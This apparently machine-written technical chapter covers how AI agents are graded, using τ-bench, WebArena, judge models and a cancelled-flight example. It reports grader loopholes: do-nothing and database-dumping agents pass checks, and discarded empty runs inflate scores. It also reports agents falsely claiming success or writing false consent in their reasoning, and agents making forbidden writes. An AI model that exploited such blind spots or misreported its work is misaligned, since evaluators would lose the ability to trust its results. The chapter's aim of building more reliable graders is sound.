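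In some τ-bench tasks, the right outcome is to change nothing, for example when a customer wants a ticket change that the policy forbids. The database then matches the gold state even if the agent never replies. An agent that did nothing scored 6% on the retail tasks and 38% on the airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. An agent that printed the entire database scored 9.6% on retail and 40% on airline, because it also passed tasks where the check only looked for a piece of text from the data.

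Zhu and colleagues describe these results as overestimates of 38% and 40%. This is true of the two trivial agents, but a real agent may have earned the same passes by looking up the ticket and explaining the refusal, which the benchmark couldn't distinguish from silence.

For WebArena, the paper reports an overestimate of 5.2% and attributes it to string matching. Elsewhere it gives a range of 1.4 to 5.2% and attributes part of the overestimate to the judge model, which accepted an empty reply where the gold answer was "N/A", WebArena's label for an impossible request.

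All these figures describe the benchmarks as they were in 2025. Developers have since released revised versions, including τ³-bench and WebArena Verified, but faults can remain after a revision. In 2026 Yano and colleagues found that τ-bench treated an empty reply or a malformed tool call as a technical error. It retried up to three times and, if the error persisted, left the run out of the score. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with empty replies, yet its official score was 93.3%. Counting all such excluded runs as failures lowered the score to 28.7%. No database check could have prevented this, because the scoring code discarded the runs before counting them.

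### Good runs that WebArena-Lite rejected

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, measured errors in the other direction. They ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, a selection of WebArena tasks, in four settings. The agent always kept structured notes on its progress. The settings differed in whether it also had a written guide to the steps for most tasks, and in whether it was limited to 15 or 25 actions. The original evaluator graded every run, and human reviewers then checked each run it had failed. The reviewers looked first at the state of the website, then at screenshots, the results of the agent's actions and its final answer. They changed a fail to a pass only if this evidence showed that the agent had done what the task asked.

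| Setting | Passed by the evaluator | Passed after review | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, 15 actions | 49 (29.70%) | 58 (35.15%) | 9 (5.45 points) |
| Notes and guide, 15 actions | 49 (29.70%) | 61 (36.97%) | 12 (7.27 points) |
| Notes, 25 actions | 43 (26.06%) | 57 (34.55%) | 14 (8.49 points) |
| Notes and guide, 25 actions | 51 (30.91%) | 63 (38.18%) | 12 (7.27 points) |

The evaluator missed 47 successes, about a fifth of the 239 counted after the review. The errors also affected comparisons between settings. With 15 actions, the guide appeared to make no difference, but the corrected results showed three more successes with it than without it. With 25 actions, the guide's advantage shrank from eight tasks to six. Neither corrected difference is statistically significant, and each setting had only one run per task.

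Some of the missed successes were correct answers in the wrong format, and others were changes to a website that the final check didn't recognise. In a third group, the agent got the right result and then ended the run with an invalid command. Whether these last runs are false fails is debatable, because Yano and colleagues treat malformed tool calls as agent errors, and an agent that can't finish properly would be a nuisance in practice. If the format matters, the acceptance contract should specify it.

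The reviewers looked only at runs marked as failures, so the audit doesn't measure false passes. The corrected scores are therefore too high if the evaluator also accepted some bad runs, as Zhu and colleagues' results for WebArena suggest it might have. Subtracting one paper's figure from the other's wouldn't give the true score, because the papers used different agents and task sets. The audit's results are consistent with AgentRewardBench, an earlier study that Gan and colleagues cite as finding that rule-based evaluators can under-report success.

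### Four runs to try on any check

Running a few simple agents through the grader before using it would have revealed most of the faults described in this section.

The simplest is an agent that does nothing. It should fail every task that requires a change or a reply, and its runs should still appear in the total. Running it through the whole scoring process, rather than the check alone, would also have exposed the missing runs that Yano and colleagues found. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks. Only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, had published a score for a trivial agent, which was a search engine.

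Another agent should give every possible answer. For a text check, it prints all the data it can reach. For a check on the final state, it takes every action that might be acceptable, such as both a refund and a rebooking. If this agent passes, the check needs to limit what else the answer or the database may contain.

A correct reference run should pass the check. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates training tasks for agents, runs the gold actions for each new task on a fresh copy of the database. Every call has to succeed, and the agent must be able to find every identifier it needs in the records or the conversation. A reference run that followed the written instructions would have revealed the mismatch between PostgreSQL and Spark SQL in Terminal-Bench. Reference runs are worth repeating from time to time because checks can stop working, as OSWorld's did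 when the websites changed.

Finally, the check should also pass a correct run that takes a different route from the gold answer. The run might use a different tool, as Chow and colleagues' agent did, or reach a different outcome that the contract allows. A colleague who hasn't seen the gold answer should choose this run, because the person who wrote the answer is likely to think of the same route again.

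The code for the cancelled flight should return these verdicts:

| Trial run | One refund or rebooking | No other change | Voucher rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Undecided | Pass | Pass |
| Rebooks, then refunds the new booking | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Reference run: agreed rebooking to Friday evening | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Same rebooking, made with a different tool | Pass | Pass | Pass |
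| Agreed refund with a $150 voucher | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The agent that does nothing passes two of the three requirements, because it can't break a rule about changes without making any. A grader that averaged the three results, or treated "undecided" as a pass, would give the agent credit for an episode in which the traveller got no help.

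## Writing a judge model's instructions and choosing what it sees

The grading code for the cancelled flight doesn't check whether the traveller agreed to the change before the agent made it, whether the option suits her needs or whether the agent's reply is true. It also returns "undecided" when the agent changes nothing. Settling these points requires reading the conversation, which a judge model can do for thousands of episodes. The judge's accuracy depends on how the criteria are worded, what evidence it receives and what kind of verdict it has to give.

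### Criteria that point to evidence

A first draft of the consent criterion might be "The agent obtained the traveller's consent." Suppose the agent moves her to the Friday evening flight, then asks whether that is all right, and she says yes. A judge could reasonably pass this episode, although the contract forbids acting first and asking afterwards. Adding "before making the change" fixes the order, but a judge might still treat "I really need to get to Washington" as consent to a rebooking. A third draft closes both gaps:

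> Find the tool call that made the refund or rebooking. Before that call, did the agent describe this option, and did the traveller then explicitly say yes to it? Quote the description, the yes and the call, with their step numbers.

To pass the episode, the judge now has to quote a yes that comes before the call and give the step where it appears. Code can confirm that the quoted words appear at that step, and a person can check the verdict without rereading the whole transcript. Writing the criterion also exposes a gap in the contract, which doesn't specify whether a voucher needs its own yes. The airline's policy owner should decide that, because a judge that has to guess may answer differently each time.

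The other criteria follow the same pattern.

| | Pass if | Evidence to quote | Not enough for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The agent described the refund or rebooking and the traveller explicitly said yes, both before the tool call | The description, the yes and the call | A complaint, thanks or silence; a yes after the call |
| Traveller's needs | The new flight reaches Washington before noon on Saturday, or she chose a refund | The arrival time in the flight record, or her choice | Her acceptance of a later flight |
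| Reply | Every refund, rebooking or voucher that the agent reported matches a database row, and it reported every row | Each claim beside its row | A polite or confident closing message |
| No change (only if the code finds no refund or rebooking) | The agent offered at least one option and she turned down everything it offered | The offer and the refusal | An episode in which the agent offered nothing |

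The last row stops an agent that does nothing from passing on the grounds that the traveller accepted neither option.

Judges can misapply even clear criteria. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared the verdicts of 18 models with human labels on 2,458 rubric items. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, covers reports by research agents and trajectories of coding agents. They found two main kinds of error in the wrong verdicts of leading models. One is *partial satisfaction*, in which the judge accepts evidence for part of a criterion as enough for all of it. In an example condensed from a real case, a coding agent had to keep its hidden instructions secret. It refused to reveal a secret key but cited the hidden rule as its reason, and the judge passed it because it had refused. The other is *requirement expansion*, in which the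 judge demands something that the criterion doesn't mention, such as particular wording. The flight judge's instructions should therefore state that every part of a criterion must hold and that nothing else counts, so that an agent doesn't fail on consent because, for example, it didn't apologise.

How strict a judge's instructions should be depends on the model. When Peng and colleagues told judges to require explicit and complete satisfaction, Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding items rose by 11.8 points and Kimi K2.6's fell by 9.2. A prompt that works for one judge therefore needs testing on another.

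The judge also needs a way to decline. El Filali and Bedar recommend letting it answer "Unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, which reduces invented verdicts. For the flight task, the judge and the code can both return "undecided".

The best judges came close to human annotators when the criteria were well specified. RuVerBench uses *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of satisfied items that the judge passes and the share of unsatisfied items that it fails. Guessing scores 50.

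| | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 7,100 tokens | 49,400 tokens |
| Best judge | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5 | 90.5 |

A token is a word or part of a word. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the final labels came from reconciling the annotators' own. The judges' figures are also inflated, because Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, and a rubric in everyday use may contain many more of those. In the coding trajectories, judges had the most trouble with criteria about tool use and about system and project rules. The consent criterion is of this kind because it depends on the order of messages and tool calls.

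### What the judge sees

The flight judge needs everything the criteria require it to quote: the messages and tool calls in order, the flight record and the new database rows. *trajectory-judge* (2026) varied a judge's input separately from its instructions. The judge needed to see the agent's steps to catch faults that left the agent's reply unchanged. Changing the instructions helped with only two kinds of fault, a wrong tool and an invented argument.

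However, showing the judge everything can make it agree less often with human graders. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic judges with people who graded six web agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. The paper's own judge, WebJudge, works in three steps. A model first lists the key points of the task, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those above a threshold. Finally, it gives a verdict based on the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs. A judge that relied on the last screenshot reached 79.5%, and one that received all the screenshots reached 78.7%.

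The judge that received every screenshot also read the agent's final reply, unlike WebJudge, and Xue and colleagues attribute many of its false passes to untrue claims in those replies. A flight judge has to see the reply for the criterion about whether it is true, but it can judge consent and the traveller's needs in a separate call that leaves the reply out.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether hiding the agent's closing message helps judges detect false successes, in which the agent announces a completed action but the benchmark marks the run as failed. Five models judged 295 customer-service episodes from τ²-bench. Their scores are given as AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message. The same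 model scored 0.58 with the full transcript, 0.58 with a checklist, and 0.63 with the benchmark's full task specification added. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, but unlike the judges, it had been trained on labelled examples.

Advani concludes that judges mistake confident language for evidence of completion. That is probably part of the explanation, but the labels may also make the judges look worse than they were. An agent that made a forbidden cancellation and truthfully reported it would count as a false success, and so would one that acted correctly but was marked as failing because the gold answer was wrong. A judge asked whether the agent completed the task could reasonably pass either. The judges also couldn't see the database, so they had to infer from the transcript whether an action had taken effect. The flight judge avoids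 this by receiving the database rows.

It is best not to show the judge the agent's private reasoning, because the agent can write "the traveller has agreed" there when she hasn't. *EVIDENT* (2026), a method for judging agents that operate graphical interfaces, doesn't count an agent's thoughts as evidence unless the same information is visible on the screen. Its judge first lists what the screenshots show, without deciding whether the task succeeded, and then compares the agent's claims with the list.

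### One verdict or one for each criterion

A judge can give one verdict on the whole episode or a separate one on each criterion. Separate verdicts show which requirement failed, but the evidence on their accuracy seems contradictory.

Peng and colleagues compared judging one rubric item per call with judging several at once. Grouping items made little consistent difference on research reports. On the much longer coding trajectories, every model they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five items, often by more than ten points.

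Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, favour putting everything in one call. They compared five designs:

- a single call with the whole rubric
- the same, after a model has rewritten the rubric in more detail
- one yes-or-no call for each item on a list, with the results added up
- a tree of subcriteria written by a model, with weights fitted to synthetic examples
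- a prompt tuned automatically on synthetic examples

The table gives the average distance between GPT-4.1's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale. A dash marks an untested combination.

| Design | Student essays | Replies to harmful requests | Biology answers | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, one call | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Rewritten rubric | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
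| One call per item | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Weighted subcriteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Tuned prompt | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The report's headline figure, a cut in errors of 9 to 25 percentage points with the single rubric, measures the benefit of a stronger model rather than a simpler design, because the baselines were weaker models that used the same rubric. The table is better evidence about design. The single call was clearly best on the replies to harmful requests and had the lowest error on the agent runs, but the differences on essays and biology answers were mostly small. Smaller models did better on the biology answers with one call per item, which cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155.

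The two studies also set the judges different tasks. RAND's experts gave each response one overall score, which a sum of small verdicts may predict poorly. Peng and colleagues' annotators judged each criterion separately, as the flight contract requires. The contract already supplies the criteria, so a model doesn't have to rewrite them or invent subcriteria and weights, as one does in some of RAND's more elaborate designs. For a short flight conversation, one call that returns a separate verdict on each criterion is a reasonable start. If the transcripts run to tens of thousands of tokens, one call per criterion is safer.

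### Yes or no, a scale or a comparison

Peng and colleagues chose yes-or-no labels because people can reproduce them, whereas a scale needs a definition of each level and more subjective calibration. For example, consent either came before the tool call or didn't. A score of 3 out of 5 for "suits the traveller's needs" would be hard to interpret when she either reaches the wedding or misses it. Scales make more sense for qualities that come in degrees, such as the persuasiveness of an essay, and RAND's judges scored such qualities on scales with moderate errors.

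Another option is to show the judge two episodes and ask which is better. This can help choose between two versions of an agent, but it doesn't establish that either is acceptable. The judge would have to pick a winner even if both episodes were good, such as the Friday rebooking and the agreed refund, or if both were forbidden rebookings.

Judges comparing two candidates are also prone to *position bias*, a tendency to favor whichever comes first or whichever comes second. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times, reversing their verdict, in 24% to 53% of pairs. The problem may be smaller for agent trajectories. *AgentLens* (2026), which compares coding agents, found in two checks of average scores that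 order had only a secondary effect. But averages can hide reversals in individual pairs, so running each comparison in both orders is still worthwhile.

Comparing two long trajectories also doubles what the judge has to read. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), accuracy dropped sharply beyond 32,000 tokens. The drop was steepest for judges that compared pairs, and several evaluators did worse than chance.

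### One call or several

The same judge can give different verdicts on the same episode, so some designs call it several times and take the majority. On RuVerBench, most of the gain came within three to five votes, and the gain was larger for coding trajectories. More votes can't correct an error that the model makes every time. A vote among different models might correct some of those errors, because the three leading judges shared only 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding trajectories. But Peng and colleagues' voting experiment used repeated votes from a single model.

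A vote taken on one day also won't show whether the judge's decisions change over time. When *trajectory-judge* reran an August judge in October with the same input, the judge repeated only 289 of 400 decisions. Anyone comparing scores across months should therefore regrade the older episodes with the current judge.

### Judges that can inspect the environment

A judge can also be an agent, with tools to query a database, open a file or search the web. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on 516 trajectories from 155 tasks in web search, data systems and office software. For the data and office tasks, they replayed the original agent's actions to recreate the final state, which the judge could inspect.

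| | Reads the record only | Can also use tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 75.1 | not tested |

The scores are F₁ values multiplied by 100. Tools raised both models' scores by about 13 points, and DeepSeek with tools overtook the best judge without them. GPT-5 mini with tools did not, so a stronger model without tools can still beat a weaker one that has them. Even 77 is a modest score, because a judge that passed everything would score 67 if half the trajectories were good and F₁ counted passes.

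Allowing more rounds of tool use helped, especially when the limit was low, but more reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at medium effort and 73.8 at high. Its gain from tools was largest on presentation files, at 31 points, and smallest on Postgres databases, at under two. A tool is most useful when the record lacks the deciding fact. In the flight task, code can fetch the relevant rows and give them to an ordinary judge, so an inspecting judge would add cost without much benefit. An inspecting judge makes more sense when nobody can predict which facts will matter, for example when an agent has edited a long presentation.

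A judge with access to the facts can still give a verdict that doesn't follow from them. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that inspected the same database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The judge that had also received a false warning, presented as an expert's pre-screening, marked the run as failed. The flight judge should therefore receive the database rows but not the code's verdicts on them.

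### Length and self-preference

Judge models tend to favour longer answers when grading text, and they can also favour longer runs when grading trajectories. *Aligning Agents via Planning* describes an "effort bias", in which judges reward tool calls that are irrelevant to the task. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, Advani found that judges treated longer and more complex sequences of calls as signs of success, even when no call had changed anything. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes measuring this bias by padding a good trajectory with repeated steps, but so far reports results only for text, where a small judge preferred the padded answer 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi. Criteria that name the deciding evidence should limit this bias, because extra searches don't make up for missing evidence.

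*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour output from its own model family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a study of complaint handling, each of four judges gave its largest relative advantage to service agents from its own family. *AgentLens* had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same coding trajectories, from agents built on the same two models. The judges picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% each preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5% each preferred the other's. Both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average, so the bias affected close decisions more than the ranking.

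A rubric doesn't remove self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found it when judges applied written criteria, particularly for outputs that a judge recognised as its own. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different family than any agent under test. If the agents come from every major family, a second judge can at least show which results depend on the choice of judge.

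### A release gate that ignored its judge

Even a good judge is useful only if something acts on its verdicts. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and places the order once the customer confirms. A program generated the test conversations by sampling scenarios such as cancellations and dietary restrictions. Each conversation usually had five to nine customer messages.

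A judge model marked each conversation, or round, as pass or fail on three criteria: intent, brand voice and personalisation. It could also add a note about a suspected bug. A separate release gate gave the overall verdict. In one batch of 100 rounds, the gate flagged nothing, while human review confirmed 23 defects. In an earlier batch, the gate had caught two of nine recurring problems.

Many of the defects involved several messages. In one scenario, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to "go ahead and confirm anyway". A safe agent would first have checked the items in the cart for dairy. In another, a customer asked for the total for a flat white, asked two questions about coffee, and then said to confirm the order. The agent had to connect that confirmation with a proposal from three messages earlier.

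The gate flagged no rounds for poor quality because it never read the judge's scores. It failed a round only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule in the code, so even a perfect judge could not have made it flag a poor round. In a separate set of 381 rounds, the gate did fail 121, all because the agent had returned no response.

The rubric was also at fault. The judge wrote bug notes on 125 of 220 rounds. Of these, 114 described problems with confirmation or the cart, and the judge recorded 113 of those under brand voice because the rubric had no suitable category. Half of the 30 recurring problems reviewers had identified across the batches concerned state-tracking, guardrails, recovery or safety, none of which the rubric covered. Connecting the existing scores to the gate would have made the gate flag more rounds, but with misleading reasons.

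It is less clear how much the judge also failed at *perception*, meaning that it missed defects altogether. Zhang and colleagues argue that it often detected them and that the rubric and the gate discarded what it detected. The judge's notes partly support this, since most describe problems that span several messages. But the study doesn't match the notes to the defects that people confirmed, so some may be false alarms. The judge wrote notes on 57% of rounds. Two people independently labelled a sample of 80 rounds. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and together they flagged 16 different rounds, or 20%. If the two sets of rounds are comparable, a gate that failed every round with a note would reject many good ones.

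Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories, connecting them to the gate and showing the judge how the cart and other stored facts changed between messages. They had not yet tested these fixes. They expect new categories alone to help the judge label defects more than detect them, since detection would depend on the extra evidence.

The same three failures could affect the flight grader. Suppose the agent rebooks the traveller without asking, and the episode passes.

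| Failure | What the grading record contains | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Nothing about the missing consent | Give the judge the numbered messages and tool calls, require quotations, or try another model |
| Rubric | A note about the missing consent, filed under "tone" | Add a consent criterion |
| Wiring | A fail on consent, but a pass overall | Make the overall verdict depend on the consent criterion |

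A developer can test the code that handles the judge's result without calling a model. The developer writes a result by hand in which only the consent check fails, runs it through the rest of the grader and confirms that the episode fails.

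## Deciding which requirements go to code and which to a judge

Either kind of grader could check some requirements of the flight task. A judge model could find the voucher in the database rows and compare its amount with $200, and code could search the traveller's messages for the word "yes". Several studies have run both kinds of grader on the same episodes, and their results suggest a rule for choosing between them.

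### Four graders on the same 2,160 episodes

Im made the most direct comparison. Two agents, built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, each attempted 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench 12 times. Im then graded every episode in four ways.

| Grader | What it sees | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-state scoring | The final database, the gold final state and the required actions | τ²-bench's own comparison |
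| Judge | The conversation, the tool calls and their results | GPT-4.1 mini gives one verdict on the episode |
| Judge with policy | The same, plus the airline's or shop's policy | The same |
| Two-fact check | Whether the gold actions include a write, and whether the log contains a successful one | Passes the episode if the two facts match |

When the judge graded an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with gold-state scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that gold-state scoring failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that gold-state scoring passed. A judge that passed every episode without reading it would always give the same verdict both times, and would agree with gold-state scoring on 53.4% of episodes, less than three points below the real judge.

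To find out which grader was right, two people labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing the gold answers or any grader's verdict. They judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the data or leave it alone. The table compares the graders' verdicts with the judgments on handling the request, weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes. The errors are shares of all episodes.

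| Grader | Agreement with people | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-state scoring | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Two-fact check | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| Judge with policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |

Passing every episode would have scored 56.8%, and the judge again did barely better. Gold-state scoring made more false fails than false passes, as expected from exact match. The two-fact check rarely failed a good episode, but it ignores what the agent wrote, so an agent that cancels the wrong reservation passes if the task called for a cancellation.

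### The 11 forbidden writes

In 11 of the 120 episodes, the agent made a forbidden write. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Im had shortened long transcripts to limit the judge's input, which might have removed evidence, but with the full transcripts the judge still passed 10 without the policy and all 11 with it. When given both the full transcript and the policy, the judge had the tool call, the results of the agent's look-ups and the rule that forbade the write, but didn't connect them.

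The two-fact check caught all 11 episodes, but this follows from how I defined them. I counted an episode if the people judged that the agent was wrong to write and the gold actions contained no write, and the check fails every episode in which the agent writes but the gold actions contain no write. A more informative test is the full set of 53 episodes in which the people judged that the agent made the wrong decision about changing data. Gold-state scoring caught 40 of them, the two-fact check 24 and the judge at most nine. In 25 of the 29 that the two-fact check missed, the task called for a write, but the agent wrote the wrong thing or wrote at the wrong time.

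The check also needs part of the gold answer, which a live service doesn't have. Im suggests that a service could specify for each type of request whether a write should occur. That would not be enough for cancellations, because the right decision depends on the fare, the insurance and the time of booking. Code would have to look these up, so the check would be a larger program than one that compares two facts.

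### Stronger judges, with and without the policy

GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from April 2025. Im therefore had two stronger models grade the 120 labelled episodes, using the full transcripts.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
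| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Two-fact check | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Gold-state scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as the two-fact check, and the three-point difference is well within the margin of error. With the policy, it caught every forbidden write but also marked as failures 40 of the 55 episodes that the people considered fully correct.

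Some of those 40 fails may be defensible. The human graders counted an episode as compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake along the way. But the airline policy also contains procedural rules, such as making only one tool call at a time, and a judge that applies them strictly will fail an episode that breaks one, even if it ends in the right state.

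The labels for policy compliance are the weakest part of the study. Im and a colleague labelled the episodes, and their kappa was 0.686 on whether the agent handled the request correctly, 0.477 on the decision to change data and only 0.306 on policy compliance, even after they had met to agree on a criterion and relabelled the episodes. On compliance, none of the four original graders did better than a rule that called every episode compliant, so the study can't establish which of them checks it best. The result on forbidden writes is firmer, because in 10 of the 11 episodes Im and the colleague had independently judged the write wrong. The original judge passed all 10.

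All of Im's judges came from OpenAI, and each gave a single verdict on the whole episode. A judge that has to quote the traveller's consent and the tool call might do better, but Im didn't test one.

### Desktop software, where code did better

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 generated tasks in 33 desktop applications, including office and drawing programs. The researchers compared a judge and coded checks with human verdicts on 120 tasks, using the same checklist for both. The coded checks matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the judge matched it on 95.

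The judge worked from the agent's actions and screenshots, where a serious error can be almost invisible. For example, two values typed into one spreadsheet cell look much like the same values in neighbouring cells, but code that reads the cells can tell the difference. The gap between the code and the judge was smaller on individual checklist items, with 97.3% agreement for the code and 92.2% for the judge. Tasks in the benchmark have about seven items on average, and an error on any one can change the verdict on the task.

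Much of the code's lead over the judge came from repairs. Wei and colleagues had an agent carry out 450 practice tasks, and the code and a model graded the results independently. They disagreed on 159 tasks, and the code was at fault in 76 of these. An automatic procedure fixed 68 of those faults. On the 120 tasks with human verdicts, the repairs raised the code's agreement with those verdicts from 85.2% to 94.1%. The judge's agreement was 79.2%, so without the repairs the code would have led by only six points.

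The choice of tasks also favoured code, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 that code could not fully check. In a drawing program, for example, code can confirm that an arrow exists but may not be able to check whether it visibly connects the right two boxes.

### Web tasks, where the results conflict

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses code to grade 229 of its 231 goals and a judge to grade the two that call for a subjective comparison. Agents pursue these goals, such as finding out how many sound bars cost less than $150, on three kinds of website rebuilt in the styles of different periods. On a set of test runs, the code agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge 99.87% of the time.

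That figure is weak evidence of whether the code catches bad answers, because few answers were bad. The runs came from a strong agent that had received a plan for each task, and the judge failed only 11 of its runs on 768 tasks. A grader that passed everything would have agreed with the judge 98.6% of the time. The judge also received the reference answer, so it only had to compare two short texts.

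Ishmam and Marino's testing is better evidence of the checks' quality. For each goal, a model drafted a check along with three correct answers in different wording and three near misses. Another model then tried to construct answers that the check would wrongly accept or reject. The finished check had to accept the correct answers and reject both the near misses and the gold answers to other goals. The work exposed five wrong gold answers.

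Less careful checks did much worse. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents on five benchmarks, including WebArena. When the benchmarks' own rules passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, but the rules passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. The judges' main weakness was passing failed runs. The best judge, based on GPT-4o, passed 83.1% of the successful runs, but only 69.8% of the runs it passed were successful. Newer models would probably do better.

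| Success rate on WebArena | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

Both automatic graders ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher. The errors therefore affected the agents' ranking as well as their scores.

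Two runs from the study show why neither rules nor a judge model is enough alone. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent correctly answered Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the rules failed it because they required the whole string to match. In another task, the user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent only put the right cereal in the cart, but the judge described it as purchased and passed the run. Checking the shop's records for an order would have caught this.

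### A rule for assigning requirements

These studies disagree partly because the evidence was in different places. Code did best where the application or database stored the deciding fact and the judge had to infer it from screenshots or a conversation. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Im's judge accepted forbidden writes even when it had all the relevant evidence.

The quality of the checks matters as much. The Acadia answer would pass a substring match, one of the kinds of check that Ishmam and Marino use. So better checks in code would have caught some of the successes that the rules in AgentRewardBench missed. How open-ended a requirement is also matters, because nobody can list the acceptable answers when there are too many or when they differ in unpredictable ways.

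These results support sending a requirement to code if the system records the deciding fact and someone can list or compute the acceptable values, and to a judge if the verdict depends on what somebody meant or on how good a piece of work is. The voucher goes to code because "up to $200" covers every acceptable amount. A meeting summary goes to a judge, even though the system stores every word, because nobody can list all the good summaries. If a fact matters but nothing records it, the system has to start recording it before either grader can check it.

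Many requirements have to be split before they are assigned to code or a judge. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. If code handles the whole rule, it may approve any disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody will notice that materiality was never assessed. If a judge handles the whole rule, the drawback Rhodes identifies is an unnecessary model call. Im's forbidden writes suggest that it can also reduce accuracy.

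### How much of an airline policy code can check

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) divides τ²-bench's airline policy into 43 requirements. It finds that a program that sees only the arguments of a tool call, just before the agent makes it, could enforce 14 of them, such as the limit of five passengers per booking. The other 29 depend on the conversation, on the results of earlier look-ups or on both.

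Kang and colleagues studied a guard that acts during the episode. A grader works afterwards and can read the full log and the database, so it doesn't necessarily need a judge for 29 of the 43.

| What the requirement depends on | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments of the call | 14 | 0 |
| Look-ups only | 10 | 14 |
| Conversation only | 15 | 13 |
| Both conversation and look-ups | 4 | 1 |
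| Total | 43 | 28 |

The retail figures come from *PolicyGuide* (2026), which applies the same method to the shop's policy. Code can't check any of the retail requirements from the arguments alone, because a retail call mostly contains identifiers and the relevant values are in the database. Once code can also read the look-ups, it can check about half of the requirements in each policy, 24 of 43 for the airline and 14 of 28 for retail.

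Code can check some of the requirements that depend on the conversation. One airline rule allows only one tool call at a time, which code can count. Another gives the exact message the agent must send when it transfers a customer to a human, which code can match word for word. Conversely, Kang and colleagues class a ban on offering compensation "for any other reason" as checkable from the tool call's arguments, but those don't show why the customer complained. A requirement needs a judge only when the grader has to interpret the conversation, so counting every requirement that involves dialogue overstates how many need one.

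The four airline requirements that depend on both sources could be split between code and a judge. For example, the agent may cancel a booking if it is less than 24 hours old, it is in business class, the airline has cancelled it, or the customer's insurance covers the reason for cancelling. Code can check the first three conditions from the records. A judge is needed only if all three fail and the customer has insurance, to decide whether the insurance covers the reason given.

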